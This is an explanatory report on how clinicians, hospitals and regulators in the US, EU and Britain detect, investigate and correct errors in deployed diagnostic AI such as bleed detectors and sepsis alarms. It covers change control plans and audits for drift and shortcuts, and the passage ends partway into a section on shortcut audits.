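# How Clinicians, Hospitals and Regulators Correct Diagnostic AI After Deployment, and Where Correction Fails

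## How a diagnostic AI is corrected after installation

Diagnostic AI is software that estimates, from a patient's scans or records, whether the patient has a disease or will develop one. Hospitals use it to mark suspicious spots on images, to move urgent scans up a radiologist's queue and to warn ward staff that a patient is getting worse. *AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026) reports that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared or authorised over 1,500 machine-learning devices by June 2026. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports a national survey in which 55% of hospitals used AI to help interpret medical images in 2025 and 70% used it to predict the course or risks of inpatients.

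Regulators judge diagnostic AI mostly on tests done before it is sold. After installation, the patients, scanners and habits around the software change, and errors appear that the tests did not reveal. To correct an error, a clinician or a monitoring program has to detect it, the hospital has to investigate it, the manufacturer usually has to make the repair, and sometimes a regulator has to permit it. The correction loop is this whole process, from detecting the error to checking and releasing the fix.

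### A bleed detector and a sepsis alarm

RAPID ICH is a commercial program that checks CT scans for bleeding inside the skull. At a Danish university hospital in 2021, it automatically received emergency head scans and returned suspicious slices to the image archive labeled "suspected hemorrhage". In *Real-World Integration of an Automated Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection*, Antulov, Kusk and colleagues (2026) reviewed three months of these scans, 844 in all. Two senior neuroradiologists re-read every scan without knowing what the program had flagged. Their judgment served as the *reference standard*, the best available determination of whether the patient had the disease.

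They found bleeding on 63 scans. The program had flagged 55 of those, a *sensitivity* (the share of diseased patients the AI flags) of 87.3%. It had correctly left 578 of the 781 scans without a bleed unflagged, a *specificity* (the share of healthy patients it leaves unflagged) of 74%. A first-year radiology resident reading the same scans reached 95.2% sensitivity and 90.8% specificity. The FDA clearance for that version of the program listed 89.9% and 94.3%, so its sensitivity at the hospital was close to the listed figure, but its specificity was twenty points lower. These results come from one hospital with one scanner, and another site might well get different figures.

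The bedside example is the Epic Sepsis Model, made by Epic Systems, the leading US vendor of electronic health records. Sepsis is organ damage caused by the body's response to an infection, and early treatment saves lives. The model scores each patient from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes, and a score above a set threshold triggers an alert. Its second version was running in 731 hospitals by August 2025. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) followed that version through 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems and found an *AUROC* ranging from 0.82 at the University of Michigan to 0.92. AUROC is the probability that the model scores a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it, where 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect.

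Most of the alerts were still false. With the threshold low enough to catch 60% of sepsis cases, between 13% and 26% of the patients who set off an alert went on to meet the criteria for sepsis. That threshold was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so a score of 30 would have raised an alert at Michigan but not at Emory.

AUROC does not measure *calibration*, the agreement between predicted risks and the rates at which the outcome occurs. If a well-calibrated model gives a hundred patients a 20% risk of sepsis, about twenty of them will develop it. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) gives the example of a model from a hospital where 10% of patients have sepsis, which would underestimate the risk at a hospital where 20% do. The paper also cites work on seven models of acute kidney injury over nine years, in which the models continued to rank patients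 well but became less well calibrated.

### Who holds the model

Hospitals buy most of these systems. Richwine and colleagues found that 73% of hospitals using AI on medical images get it only from sources other than their health-record vendor. Among hospitals using predictive AI of any kind, 74% have models from their health-record vendor, 68% from other companies and 55% from their own staff, though according to the survey report, much of what hospitals call self-developed may be a modified commercial product.

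A marketed device is generally a *locked model*, meaning its parameters stay fixed until the manufacturer releases a new version. If fifty radiologists reject the same kind of false alarm this week, the program will raise it again next week. All four health systems had the second version of the sepsis model tuned on their own past patients' records before switching it on, but this is different from learning from what nurses and doctors do with the alerts.

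Hospitals seldom retrain a diagnostic AI themselves because they rarely have its parameters or training data, and the regulator's authorisation covers only the version it reviewed. The manufacturer has both but still hesitates to retrain. *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (González, Fuchs and colleagues, 2024) describes re-approval as slow and very expensive, especially for small companies, and notes that privacy law may have made the original training data inaccessible. It adds that no rule set when an update was due or who should detect that a model had become unreliable. It also cites a 2024 count in which updates with new data had been reported for only 2% of FDA-approved AI devices.

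### The correction loop, step by step

*Output.* By the time an output appears, the manufacturer has fixed how the model turns an image into a result, and the hospital has decided which images reach the model. Routing software picks a program for each scan using electronic tags that name the machine, the body part and the image series. *RAISE* (Cardoso, Moosbauer and colleagues, 2023) recommends automatic checks at this point for the right type of scan, the right anatomy and acceptable image quality. It also recommends that each hospital test different alarm thresholds on its own patients before go-live. The threshold is one of the few controls a hospital has over the model's behaviour, though only some products let the hospital change it.

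*The clinician's reading.* The clinician decides what to do with the output. An *override* is a decision to act against it, as when a radiologist sees that what the AI flagged as blood is a harmless calcification and reports the scan as normal. Clinicians can also fail to override a wrong output because of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking. For example, a tired resident might glance at an unflagged scan, pass it, and miss a thin bleed along the skull. Experiments can measure how often clinicians do this.

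Either a person or a monitoring program can notice a problem with a diagnostic AI. Guan and colleagues distinguish between monitoring with and without the true diagnoses. When the hospital has the diagnoses, it computes a performance measure on recent cases and raises an alarm if the result falls more than a set margin below the value from the original validation. Without them, it can only compare recent inputs or outputs with those from an earlier period. This takes far less work because nobody has to establish who was ill, but a difference shows only that something has changed, not whether the model has become worse.

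A clinician who notices a problem with a diagnostic AI has to report it, but can supply only part of what an investigation needs. Mui, Sittig and colleagues (2026), in *AI Morbidity and Mortality*, propose a review modelled on the conferences at which surgeons discuss their bad outcomes. On their form, the clinician records the tool, the input, the output, what a safe output would have been, and the harm that followed or could have followed. Investigators then add the model version, the audit logs, the origin of the data and any similar events. Mui and colleagues have tried the scheme on five illustrative medication cases, so it has no record yet of working in a hospital.

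*Triage.* The hospital, or its vendor's help desk, sorts reports by urgency. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes 17 imaging algorithms at the Mayo Clinic, which builds many of its own, with over 10,000 runs a week. Staff file an error ticket, software ranks it by severity, and IT staff compare what happened with what should have happened. Elsewhere, responsibility is often shared more widely. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports that 74% of hospitals using predictive AI in a 2024 survey held more than one body accountable for evaluating it. Two thirds named a special committee, 60% named department leaders and 41% named IT staff.

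*Search for the cause.* It is sensible to start with the system that routes scans to the model, since the hospital controls it. At Mayo, the weekly run count of an algorithm that traces nerve fibres fell to zero because the MRI technologists had renamed an image series and the routing rule no longer recognised it. When the fault lies in the model, a buyer can do little more than describe it. Antulov and colleagues sorted their 203 false alarms and traced 71 to thickening of the brain's outer membrane, 58 to calcium deposits and 24 to tumours or the marks of surgery. Such a list is useful to the manufacturer, but it does not explain why the model confuses these things with blood, and the makers of such tools do not fully disclose how they trained them. Mabit, Lepoittevin and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Life Performance of a Commercially Available AI Tool for Post-Traumatic Intracranial Hemorrhage*,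 suggested more varied training data and a heavier penalty for misses to improve a rival bleed detector, but conceded that they could not be specific without the technical details.

One common cause is *drift*, a change after deployment in what the model receives or in what it ought to conclude. Write X for the inputs and Y for whether the patient has the disease. Then any of three things may change:

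- The inputs, P(X), while the same findings still mean the same disease. A model built on elderly patients starts to receive younger ones.
- The frequency of the disease, P(Y), while the disease looks as it always did. An outbreak fills the wards.
- The relation between the two, P(Y|X). A new guideline attaches a different diagnosis to the same findings.

Another cause, present since training, is a *shortcut*, a feature that predicts the label in the training data without being a sign of the disease. If one hospital treats more pneumonia than others, for example, the marker it prints on its X-rays can predict pneumonia. The first version of the Epic model had something close to a shortcut. It used antibiotic orders to predict sepsis, but doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection.

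The hospital can fix the routing, as Mayo did for its nerve-fibre algorithm, which it ran on request until the new rule was in place. If the product allows it, the hospital can change the threshold, though reducing false alarms increases misses, and vice versa. It can also switch the model off. Mayo retired a prostate algorithm that had stopped receiving images after a change in technical architecture, because another model could do the same job. Only retraining changes what the model has learned, and for a bought product the manufacturer does the retraining.

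A repaired model needs a trial on local patients before anyone relies on it. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (Kadoury, Hussin and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source system, installed at six Canadian hospitals, in which a model first runs in silent mode, processing live scans without showing clinicians the results. If a model in use breaches its limits, it goes back into silent mode, and if that does not resolve the problem, the hospital returns to the earlier version. Whether a buyer can do any of this depends on the product. After the switch to the new sepsis model, the old one kept running in the background at all four health systems, so Wong and colleagues could compare the two on the same patients. The new model performed better at all four. RAPID ICH does not let two versions run side by side, and the Danish group could not find out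 whether a newer version with much better published figures would have prevented their 203 false alarms.

*Release.* The manufacturer issues the new version, and the hospital installs it. Some changes need a new regulatory review before release, unless they fall under a predetermined change control plan that the FDA authorised with the device. Mayo also tells the person who filed the ticket that the problem is solved, which gives people some reason to file the next one.

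### Ten thousand scans

Suppose a hospital runs 10,000 scans through an AI with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, and 100 of them show the disease.

| | Disease | No disease | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| No alarm | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |

Only 90 of the 585 alarms are true, about 15%, even though both headline figures look excellent. Healthy patients outnumber ill ones 99 to 1, so a 5% error rate among them produces 495 false alarms. The share of true alarms rises when the disease is more common. If 200 scans showed the disease instead of 100, the unchanged model would give 180 true alarms and 490 false ones, so 27% of its alarms would be true.

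Clinicians are more likely to notice the AI's false alarms than its misses. A clinician has to look at each of the 495 false alarms and will be annoyed by most of them. The ten misses are among 9,415 unflagged scans that nobody has any special reason to look at again, so someone notices a miss only by finding the disease independently. Re-reading unflagged scans at random would turn up about one miss in every 940 scans. The Danish figures are similarly lopsided, with 203 false alarms and 8 misses, and the misses are on record because two neuroradiologists re-read every scan.

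The independent check on a diagnostic AI often comes from the radiologist who already reads every scan. Removing that reader, as some propose for normal chest X-rays, would also end the usual audits of discrepancies between readers. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (2026) suggests having radiologists report a random selection of the films that the AI has classified as normal. Without such a check, a miss is discovered only when the disease is found later. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* (2026) traced 18 breast cancers that appeared after a negative screening mammogram. Eight were found as a lump that could be felt, nine on an MRI scan for high-risk patients, and one by accident on a chest CT. The median delay was 239 days, and the AI had marked the right spot in three of the 18 cases.

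### Disagreement is not error

When a clinician overrides an AI, it takes a third source to determine which of them was wrong. The answer is less predictable than people on either side tend to assume.

Gurabi, Hosseini-Begtary and colleagues (2026), in *The AI implementation gap in trauma radiography*, ran a fracture detector on 1,174 cases that radiologists had already reported without it. The AI and the radiologists disagreed on 182 cases. Only the AI found a real fracture in 63 of these, and only the radiologist did in 71. Overall, the radiologists read 1,085 cases correctly and the AI 1,065, which implies that the radiologist was right in 101 of the disagreements and the AI in 81. A hospital that logged every disagreement as an AI error would have been wrong about 45% of the time.

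A lung-nodule tool produced the opposite result. *AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT* (Sodhi-Kalra, Jha and Digumarthy, 2026) compared the tool's output with radiologists' reports on 650 scans and found discrepancies in 84% of them. A senior chest radiologist reviewed the discrepant cases and agreed with the report in all but two. The study's design may partly explain this, since the reviewer could see the original report and was in effect deciding whether to correct a colleague. Even so, the difference between the two studies is very large. An override can be little better than a coin toss as evidence that one product erred, and close to proof that another did. A hospital can find out which is true of its own product only by adjudicating cases.

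An audit can't assume that the signed report is correct. Mabit and colleagues found three scans out of 682 on which the final report was wrong and the AI was right. The report missed a bleed on one scan and described a bleed that wasn't there on the other two. An audit that checked the AI against the reports would have counted all three as AI errors.

Sometimes the truth comes years later. Martiniussen, Bergan and colleagues (2026), in *Location of AI risk markers and associated mammographic features in screening mammograms*, looked at 61 Norwegian women with breast cancer whose two previous mammograms had both received high risk scores from at least one of two AI models. Four years before the diagnosis, the models had marked the site of the later cancer in about 60% of the cases each had flagged. Radiologists who went back to those correctly marked images, knowing where the cancer would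 appear, still classed 89% as showing nothing or nothing specific. On the day, a radiologist would have dismissed such a mark as a false alarm, and by the standards of the day would have been right. (The study picked women who did develop cancer, so it cannot tell how many similar marks came to nothing.)

For other conditions, such as sepsis, who counts as a case depends partly on the definition. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026) therefore tests the Epic model against more than one. Wong and colleagues use a definition that requires worsening organ function around the time of a suspected infection, and an infection counts as suspected when the patient has had a culture and antibiotics. Under this definition, a patient whose infection no doctor suspected is not counted as a case, so the model cannot be recorded as having missed it.

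A prediction can also change the treatment, outcome or record later used to judge it, an effect called *performativity*. For example, a sepsis alert may prompt early antibiotics that prevent organ failure, so the record shows a false alarm. An alert can also prompt the culture and antibiotics that help the patient meet the criteria for sepsis, which makes the alert look correct. Many patients go home or die of something else without the test that would have shown whether the prediction was right.

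### Kinds of evidence

No single method is enough to study the whole correction process. Laws and regulators' guidance establish who must report, repair and approve, but not whether anyone does. Retrospective audits compare old cases against a better reference standard to measure how often a model errs and check whether it relies on shortcuts. Researchers can use theory and simulation to trace what happens to a model when its corrections come from a distorted record, because in a simulation they set the true answers themselves. Experiments in which researchers know which outputs are wrong can measure how often clinicians catch them, though usually under less pressure than a real shift. Hospitals' own records of clinician feedback and automated monitoring show which problems are noticed in daily work and how staff respond, but reveal little about the problems that go unnoticed. Surveys can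 estimate how common these practices are, and incident reports and recalls show which failures became known outside the hospital.

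## What the rules require when a model changes or fails

A manufacturer that knows how to fix a model often can't release the fix straight away. In the United States, a change to a device already on sale generally requires a follow-on submission to the FDA, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. Nearly all imaging AI reaches the market through the 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer shows that its product is substantially equivalent to a *predicate*, a device already legally on sale. (High-risk devices need a fuller review called premarket approval, and novel lower-risk devices take a route called De Novo.) A 510(k) manufacturer must file again before making a major change to the device's intended use or any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. It only has to record smaller changes in its own files, but retraining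 on new data usually requires a submission.

A *predetermined change control plan* (PCCP) lets a manufacturer make planned changes to a device without filing again for each one. The manufacturer lists the changes it expects to make, and the FDA reviews the list together with the device. The FDA proposed the idea in 2019, and Congress wrote it into law in December 2022 as section 360e–4 of the U.S. Code.

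Under the statute, the FDA may authorise a plan only if the device is safe and effective without any of the planned changes, so a manufacturer cannot sell a model that isn't good enough yet by promising to fix it later. The FDA may also require performance standards for the changes, and notice if the device stops working as intended under the plan, but the law does not oblige it to do either.

### What goes into a plan

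The FDA sets out its detailed expectations in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), which it finalised that December and reissued in August 2025. The scheme has been fairly stable. *Small Change* (2025), on FDA Law Blog, found the December text close to the 2023 draft, and a summary of the reissue by the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) lists the same main parts. The recommendations are not binding, but if a manufacturer departs from an authorised plan, its device is generally "adulterated" and "misbranded" under the law, and the FDA can act to seize it or stop its sale.

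A plan has three parts: a description of modifications, a modification protocol and an impact assessment.

The *description of modifications* lists each change and the reason for it. The FDA wants a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. "Raise sensitivity from 88% to 92% by retraining on new scans from the same machines" might be acceptable, but "improve the algorithm" would be too vague. A plan can cover better measured performance, new sources of the same kind of input (such as another company's scanner), and use in a particular group of patients within the original population. The manufacturer also states how often it expects to update the model and whether every customer will get the same version or each hospital will get its own. The FDA is willing to consider plans that let software update the model automatically, though it suggests firm limits on what such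 updates can do.

The *modification protocol* is the longest part, and covers four things for every planned change.

*Data.* The manufacturer explains how it will collect new scans and establish which patients had the disease. It has to keep the test scans from the model's developers, and the test scans should generally come from different hospitals than the training scans.

The protocol specifies which parts of the model may change during retraining and which events trigger it. The FDA's examples of triggers are a certain amount of new data, observed drift and a fixed interval.

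The manufacturer sets the metrics, statistical tests and acceptance limits for testing in advance. It compares the new version with both the latest version and the original, so that a series of small declines doesn't go unnoticed. If the new version misses a limit, the manufacturer records the failure and does not release it. The manufacturer may repeat the test only if the root cause of the failure is unrelated to the plan.

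In its plan for release, the manufacturer explains how it will install the update, what it will tell users, how it will change the labelling and how it will monitor the new version. The FDA also asks whether there are criteria for going back to the previous version and whether users can decline an update.

The *impact assessment* compares the benefits and risks of each change with those of the unmodified device. It also covers how the changes affect one another and their combined effect, since two changes that are safe separately may not be safe together.

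Many changes still need a new submission. The FDA gives examples using hypothetical products, one of which checks chest X-rays for misplaced feeding tubes. Its manufacturer can retrain it for higher sensitivity and extend it to more X-ray machines because the plan covers both changes. Training it to detect a collapsed lung on the same images requires a new submission, however well the new function works. The manufacturer of a skin-lesion program can extend it to new smartphones that meet the plan's camera specifications, but needs a new submission to extend it to a thermal camera, or to offer it to patients when the FDA authorised it for clinicians. In another example, the plan covers the change, but the manufacturer has to use a different reference standard from the one it promised, and this alone is likely to require a new submission. Rewriting the plan generally requires one too.

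### A new scanner, from trigger to release

Suppose a company sells a bleed detector for two types of CT scanner, A and B. Hospitals are buying a third, type C, whose images look slightly different, and the company's authorised plan allows it to add type C by retraining. (The product and all its numbers are invented.)

Under the plan, the company retrains the model once it has 3,000 type C scans, each read by two neuroradiologists, with a third to settle disagreements. It trains on these and its older scans, then tests the retrained model on 1,600 scans that its developers have never seen, from hospitals that supplied no training data. The version on sale finds 360 of the 400 bleeds in the type A and B test scans, or 90%.

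| Test | Limit fixed in the plan | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity on type C (400 scans with a bleed) | 95% confidence interval entirely above 85% | 364 found, 91% (88–93%): pass |
| Specificity on type C (800 scans without a bleed) | 95% confidence interval entirely above 90% | 752 unflagged, 94% (92–95%): pass |
| Sensitivity on types A and B (400 scans with a bleed) | No more than 2 points below the version on sale | 340 found, 85%: fail |

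The retrained model works on the new scanner, but on the old ones it now misses twenty more bleeds in every 400. The company records the failure and does not release the version. Type C stays off the list of supported scanners, and hospitals that own one must not use the program on its scans.

The company cannot relax the last limit to five points after seeing the results. It also cannot send the new version only to hospitals with type C scanners, unless the plan already provided for separate local versions and their testing. It would probably need a new submission to do either. If it discovers that a file transfer corrupted the type A scans, it can repeat the test.

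The manufacturer might also retrain the model and test it again on the same scans, but each retest gives an inadequate model another chance to pass by luck. If that chance is 5% per attempt, ten independent attempts give a 40% chance of at least one pass. The FDA therefore asks manufacturers who reuse test data how they will prevent this kind of bias.

If the new version had found 354 of the bleeds on types A and B, it would have passed. The company would then add type C to the labelling, publish the new performance figures and tell its customers, without a further submission. It would monitor the new version's results on type C scanners and return to the old version if they crossed the plan's rollback limit.

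### How many devices have plans

Few manufacturers have adopted predetermined change control plans. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) identified 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Only 43 of them (5.4%) had a plan, according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). The researchers called this a missed opportunity and suspected unidentified barriers.

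*Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices*, a newer count that runs to April 2026, reports 34 radiology AI devices with plans, compared with 870 on the FDA's list, or about 4%. That share understates current interest in plans because many of the 870 reached the market before plans existed. The FDA cleared 22 of the 34 in 2025. Most of the planned changes were to retrain the model on new data, make it compatible with more equipment or optimise the algorithm.

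The public can see only part of a plan. The FDA recommends that a device's public summary describe the planned changes, the test methods, the performance a new version must reach and how users will hear about it. Manufacturers may leave out trade secrets. Of the plans that Dabek and colleagues examined, 90% had a public list of modifications and 72% had all four elements they looked for. The radiology review scored the public summaries on an eight-point scale drawn from the FDA's guidance, and the scores ranged from 0 to 8 with a mean of 5. The review found that no summary mentioned continuous performance monitoring or a predefined level of drift that would trigger retraining. The unpublished plans may well contain both, but a hospital choosing between two products can't tell from the public record.

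These counts are also counts of permission to change a device. A manufacturer can leave a planned change unmade without breaching its plan, so a device with a PCCP may have had several updates or none. Rules and authorisations establish what a manufacturer may or must do, but finding out what it did takes other evidence. In the 2024 count mentioned earlier, only 2% of FDA-approved AI devices had reported updates with new data, which does not suggest that manufacturers are rushing to retrain.

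### Reporting harm and malfunction

*Post-market surveillance* is the collection and review of safety and performance data after a device goes on sale. Diagnostic AI must meet the same US surveillance requirements as every other medical device, as the industry association AdvaMed notes in its *AI Policy Roadmap* (2025).

The manufacturer must tell the FDA when it learns that its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. It must also report a malfunction that would be likely to cause or contribute to either if it happened again. The deadline is usually 30 days, but it is five working days when the event requires action to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm.

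A hospital's duty is narrower. If a device may have contributed to a death, the hospital must report it to both the FDA and the manufacturer within ten working days. If a device may have contributed to a serious injury, the hospital has the same deadline but must report only to the manufacturer. Reporting malfunctions and near misses is voluntary. If the 203 false alarms in the Danish study had happened in an American hospital, the hospital would not have had to report any of them. It would have had to report the eight missed bleeds only if it had reason to think that the program contributed to a death or serious injury, which is hard to establish when a radiologist also reads every scan.

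The manufacturer's duty is also hard to apply to ordinary misses. A bleed detector with a stated sensitivity of 90% misses a tenth of all bleeds even when it works to specification, so a single miss is not obviously a malfunction. The FDA seems aware of this gap. It asks manufacturers who submit a plan how they will track misdiagnoses that do not meet the criteria for an adverse event, but few manufacturers have plans.

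A clinician can get slightly more by complaining directly to the manufacturer. Quality-system rules require the company to log complaints about a device's performance and either investigate them or record why it did not. FDA inspectors can ask to see these records, but a complaint does not entitle the clinician to a repair.

No US rule requires hospitals to monitor how well the models they buy perform. *Approaches for managing changes for AI-enabled devices* (Paulsen, 2024) cites FDA leaders' view that AI should be monitored in the setting where it is used. In January 2025, the agency published draft guidance on managing AI devices throughout their life. The guidance was still a draft in October 2026, when the FDA put it among its top priorities for the coming year (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*).

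People disagree about how much surveillance to add. In *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* (2025), the Paragon Health Institute proposes concentrating AI-specific surveillance on devices whose outputs are unpredictable and could cause meaningful harm, and leaving the rest to existing safety rules. This would save effort, but someone would have to judge in advance which models are predictable, and the Danish hospital had no obvious reason to expect a twenty-point fall in specificity.

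### Recall and withdrawal

Manufacturers start most recalls. In device law, a software update that removes a health risk can count as a recall, even if no device is sent back. A manufacturer that corrects or removes a device to reduce a risk to health must tell the FDA within ten working days.

The FDA can also act against a manufacturer's wishes. If it finds a reasonable probability that a device would cause serious harm or death, it can order the company to stop distributing the device and to tell hospitals to stop using it. After giving the company a chance to be heard, the FDA can order a recall. If a device has premarket approval, the FDA can withdraw that approval.

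The FDA can even ban a device under federal law if the device presents substantial deception or "an unreasonable and substantial risk of illness or injury". Since 2022 it has been able to ban one use of a device and leave the others legal. That could suit a model that works for adults but fails for children. However, the FDA has to issue a formal regulation for each ban, and it has rarely banned a device.

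All of these powers are meant for dangerous products. They are poorly suited to a more common problem with diagnostic AI, a model that works adequately at most hospitals but badly at one. In that case, the hospital decides whether to stop using the model. It can switch the model off without a regulator's permission, and US device law does not require it to decide beforehand who may do so.

### The European Union

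In European law, medical devices are approved by *notified bodies*, organisations that national governments designate to assess products. Under the Medical Device Regulation of 2017, a manufacturer generally needs its notified body's approval for changes that could affect a certified device's safety or performance. Manufacturers must report serious incidents within 15 days, within ten if someone has died or unexpectedly suffered a serious deterioration in health, and within two if there is a serious threat to public health. The definition of a serious incident includes those that led to harm indirectly or might have done so, so it fits diagnostic software, which harms patients mainly through what clinicians do or fail to do.

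Manufacturers also have to report a statistically significant rise in less serious incidents if it could change the balance of benefit and risk. A doubling of the false-alarm rate could qualify, though nobody would report a single false alarm. Hospitals' duties depend mostly on national law. If a device presents an unacceptable risk, national authorities can demand corrective action, and if the manufacturer does not act, they can restrict, withdraw or recall the device.

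The AI Act of 2024 adds a second layer for high-risk AI, a category that takes in medical AI whenever a notified body has to assess it. Three of its provisions bear on the correction loop:

- Changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment do not count as a "substantial modification", so they need no fresh assessment under the Act. This resembles a PCCP, but it does not remove whatever approval the device rules require for the same change.
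- The provider has to run a monitoring system that collects and analyses performance data throughout the product's life.
- A hospital has to give the oversight of the system to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If it has reason to think that the system presents a risk to health or safety, it must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend use.

The last of these goes further than any American rule because it makes switching off a model a duty for the hospital rather than a choice. It does not specify who in the hospital should decide.

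Under the 2024 text of the AI Act, these duties were to apply to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2027. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments the European Commission proposed in November 2025, postpones the start to 2 August 2028 at the latest. In December 2025 the Commission also proposed moving medical devices into the part of the Act where most of the high-risk requirements do not apply directly. A hospital would therefore be unwise to base its procedures on the AI Act alone.

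### Britain and the Royal College of Radiologists

In Great Britain the regulator is the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA). Regulations that strengthened manufacturers' surveillance duties took effect on 16 June 2025, with deadlines similar to the EU's for reporting serious incidents. For planned changes, the MHRA and the American and Canadian regulators published five non-binding guiding principles for PCCPs in 2023.

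The fullest account of what a hospital should do comes from a professional body. The Royal College of Radiologists, in *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (2026), addresses radiology and cancer departments in the National Health Service (NHS). (It dates the surveillance regulations to 1 October 2024, which is the date it also gives for separate rules on medical radiation.)

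The College starts with an inventory. The radiation rules already require British providers to list any software that helps interpret images made with ionising radiation. The list must include the company, the brand, the current version, and the years in which they installed the product and that version. The College suggests listing other AI devices as well. Without the version and its date, nobody can tell whether a change in results followed an update.

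In one of its case studies, a routine software upgrade to the mammography machines at a breast-screening site tripled the share of women whom the AI marked for recall, to nearly half of all studies, even though the AI itself had not changed. Setting a new threshold for the upgraded machines brought the rate back to what clinicians expected. In another case, after an update to an AI tool that measures lung nodules, a department compared the old and new versions on the same scans. The two versions gave different nodule counts in 80% of cases, and in about 20% of patients the difference in measured size was large enough to alter the follow-up.

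The College describes a baseline audit of a tool that detects collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. The department first runs the tool in silent mode and compares its results with the radiologists' reports. An expert settles the discrepancies. The department can then calculate the *enhanced detection rate*, which is the number of collapsed lungs that the AI found and the report missed, divided by the total number confirmed. Once the tool is live, the department repeats the audit to look for changes. A rise in disagreement between the AI and the radiologists from 3% to 8% over two audits, for instance, could prompt a review of the affected cases and closer monitoring until someone finds the cause.

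When the AI and the report agree, nobody looks at the scan again, so this method counts a collapsed lung that both missed as a correct negative. Suppose 100 patients have a collapsed lung. The AI flags 85, the radiologist catches ten of the others, and both miss five. The audit finds only 95 cases and puts the AI's sensitivity at 89% instead of 85%. Having experts re-read a random sample of the agreed negatives would help to correct this, but it would take radiologists' time. The error matters less for detecting change, as long as the department uses the same method every time.

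The College asks for much more reporting than American law requires. It says departments should report adverse incidents to the MHRA whether or not the vendor is involved. These include events that almost caused an injury or that affected the diagnosis or treatment a patient could receive, so a bleed that the AI missed and a radiologist caught late could count. Departments should also discuss AI errors at their regular learning meetings and share audit findings with other hospitals. The College also supplies questions for the vendor, including how it investigates false positives and false negatives that customers raise and whether it rechecks performance after an update.

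The guidance is less definite about who can stop a tool. The College wants each department to name a person responsible for monitoring, who reports regularly to the clinical director. If disagreement rises or sensitivity falls, it mentions extra sampling, closer monitoring and temporary suspension as possible responses, and leaves the thresholds to local meetings. But it doesn't say who can order a suspension. A department could therefore follow the guidance fully and still not know who is allowed to turn off a bleed detector that stops working properly on a Friday night. Departments could fix this easily by giving a named person on each shift that authority and setting a written limit beyond which they should use it.

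American professional guidance is similar. In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI published voluntary guidance that asks hospitals to set up AI governance, monitor the quality of their tools and report safety events confidentially. All of this guidance describes what careful hospitals should do, not whether they do it.

### Who can start a change

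Under a PCCP, the manufacturer proposes the changes, the triggers and the acceptance limits, and the FDA agrees to them. The FDA's guidance mentions clinicians mainly as people the manufacturer should keep informed. A radiologist who has documented fifty false alarms of the same kind cannot invoke the plan, even if it describes the retraining that would fix them. This is the main objection to relying on these plans for correction, since clinicians are often the first to see the errors.

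The usual argument for agreeing tests in advance is that they protect patients from hasty fixes, and there is good reason to believe it. The lung-nodule update was routine, yet for about a fifth of patients it changed the measured size by enough to alter follow-up decisions. In the scanner example, clinicians with type C machines would reasonably have pressed for the new version, which would have missed more bleeds on the other machines. Clinicians can also be wrong about the AI. In the fracture study described earlier, the AI was right in 81 of its 182 disagreements with radiologists, so changing the model after every complaint would often have made it worse.

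I think this defence is right about releasing a change but mostly irrelevant to starting one. The acceptance limits would block a bad version no matter who had asked for the retraining, so clinicians could have a right to request it without weakening the tests. However, the manufacturer would have to pay for retraining runs that might produce nothing usable, so a sensible trigger would have a fairly high threshold, such as twenty errors of the same kind, confirmed by independent readers, from at least three hospitals.

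The FDA's guidance allows this because it lets the manufacturer propose the triggers. Hospitals could also ask for such a clause before they sign the purchase contract, when they have more bargaining power than they will afterward.

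## Retrospective audits: shortcuts and missed cases

Retrospective audits like the Danish study of the bleed detector count a model's errors, but an audit can also show why they happen. Many audits look for shortcuts, because a model that relies on one can still do very well in its developer's own tests. Developers usually test a model on images set aside from the same collection as the training images, so if a hospital's marker is correlated with pneumonia in the training images, it is correlated with pneumonia in the test images too.

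To expose a shortcut, an auditor has to separate it from the disease. There are three common ways to do this:

- Test the model on patients from a hospital that supplied no training data, which is a form of *external validation*. A shortcut that exists only at the original hospitals stops helping, and accuracy falls.
- Add the suspected feature to an image, or remove it, and leave the rest alone. If the output changes, the model is using the feature.
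- Compare patients who have the feature with patients who don't. If the model finds the disease far more reliably in patients with the feature, it may be detecting the feature instead of the disease.

An auditor can run an external validation without suspecting a particular shortcut. But accuracy can fall at a new hospital for other reasons, such as sicker patients or a different way of labelling scans. The other two tests point to a specific feature, but somebody has to think of that feature first.

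### Models that recognised the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) assembled 158,323 chest X-rays for *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. The images came from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained a neural network to detect pneumonia using the NIH and Mount Sinai images, and kept the Indiana images for testing. The network's AUROC was 0.931 on new images from the two training hospitals but 0.815 on the Indiana images.

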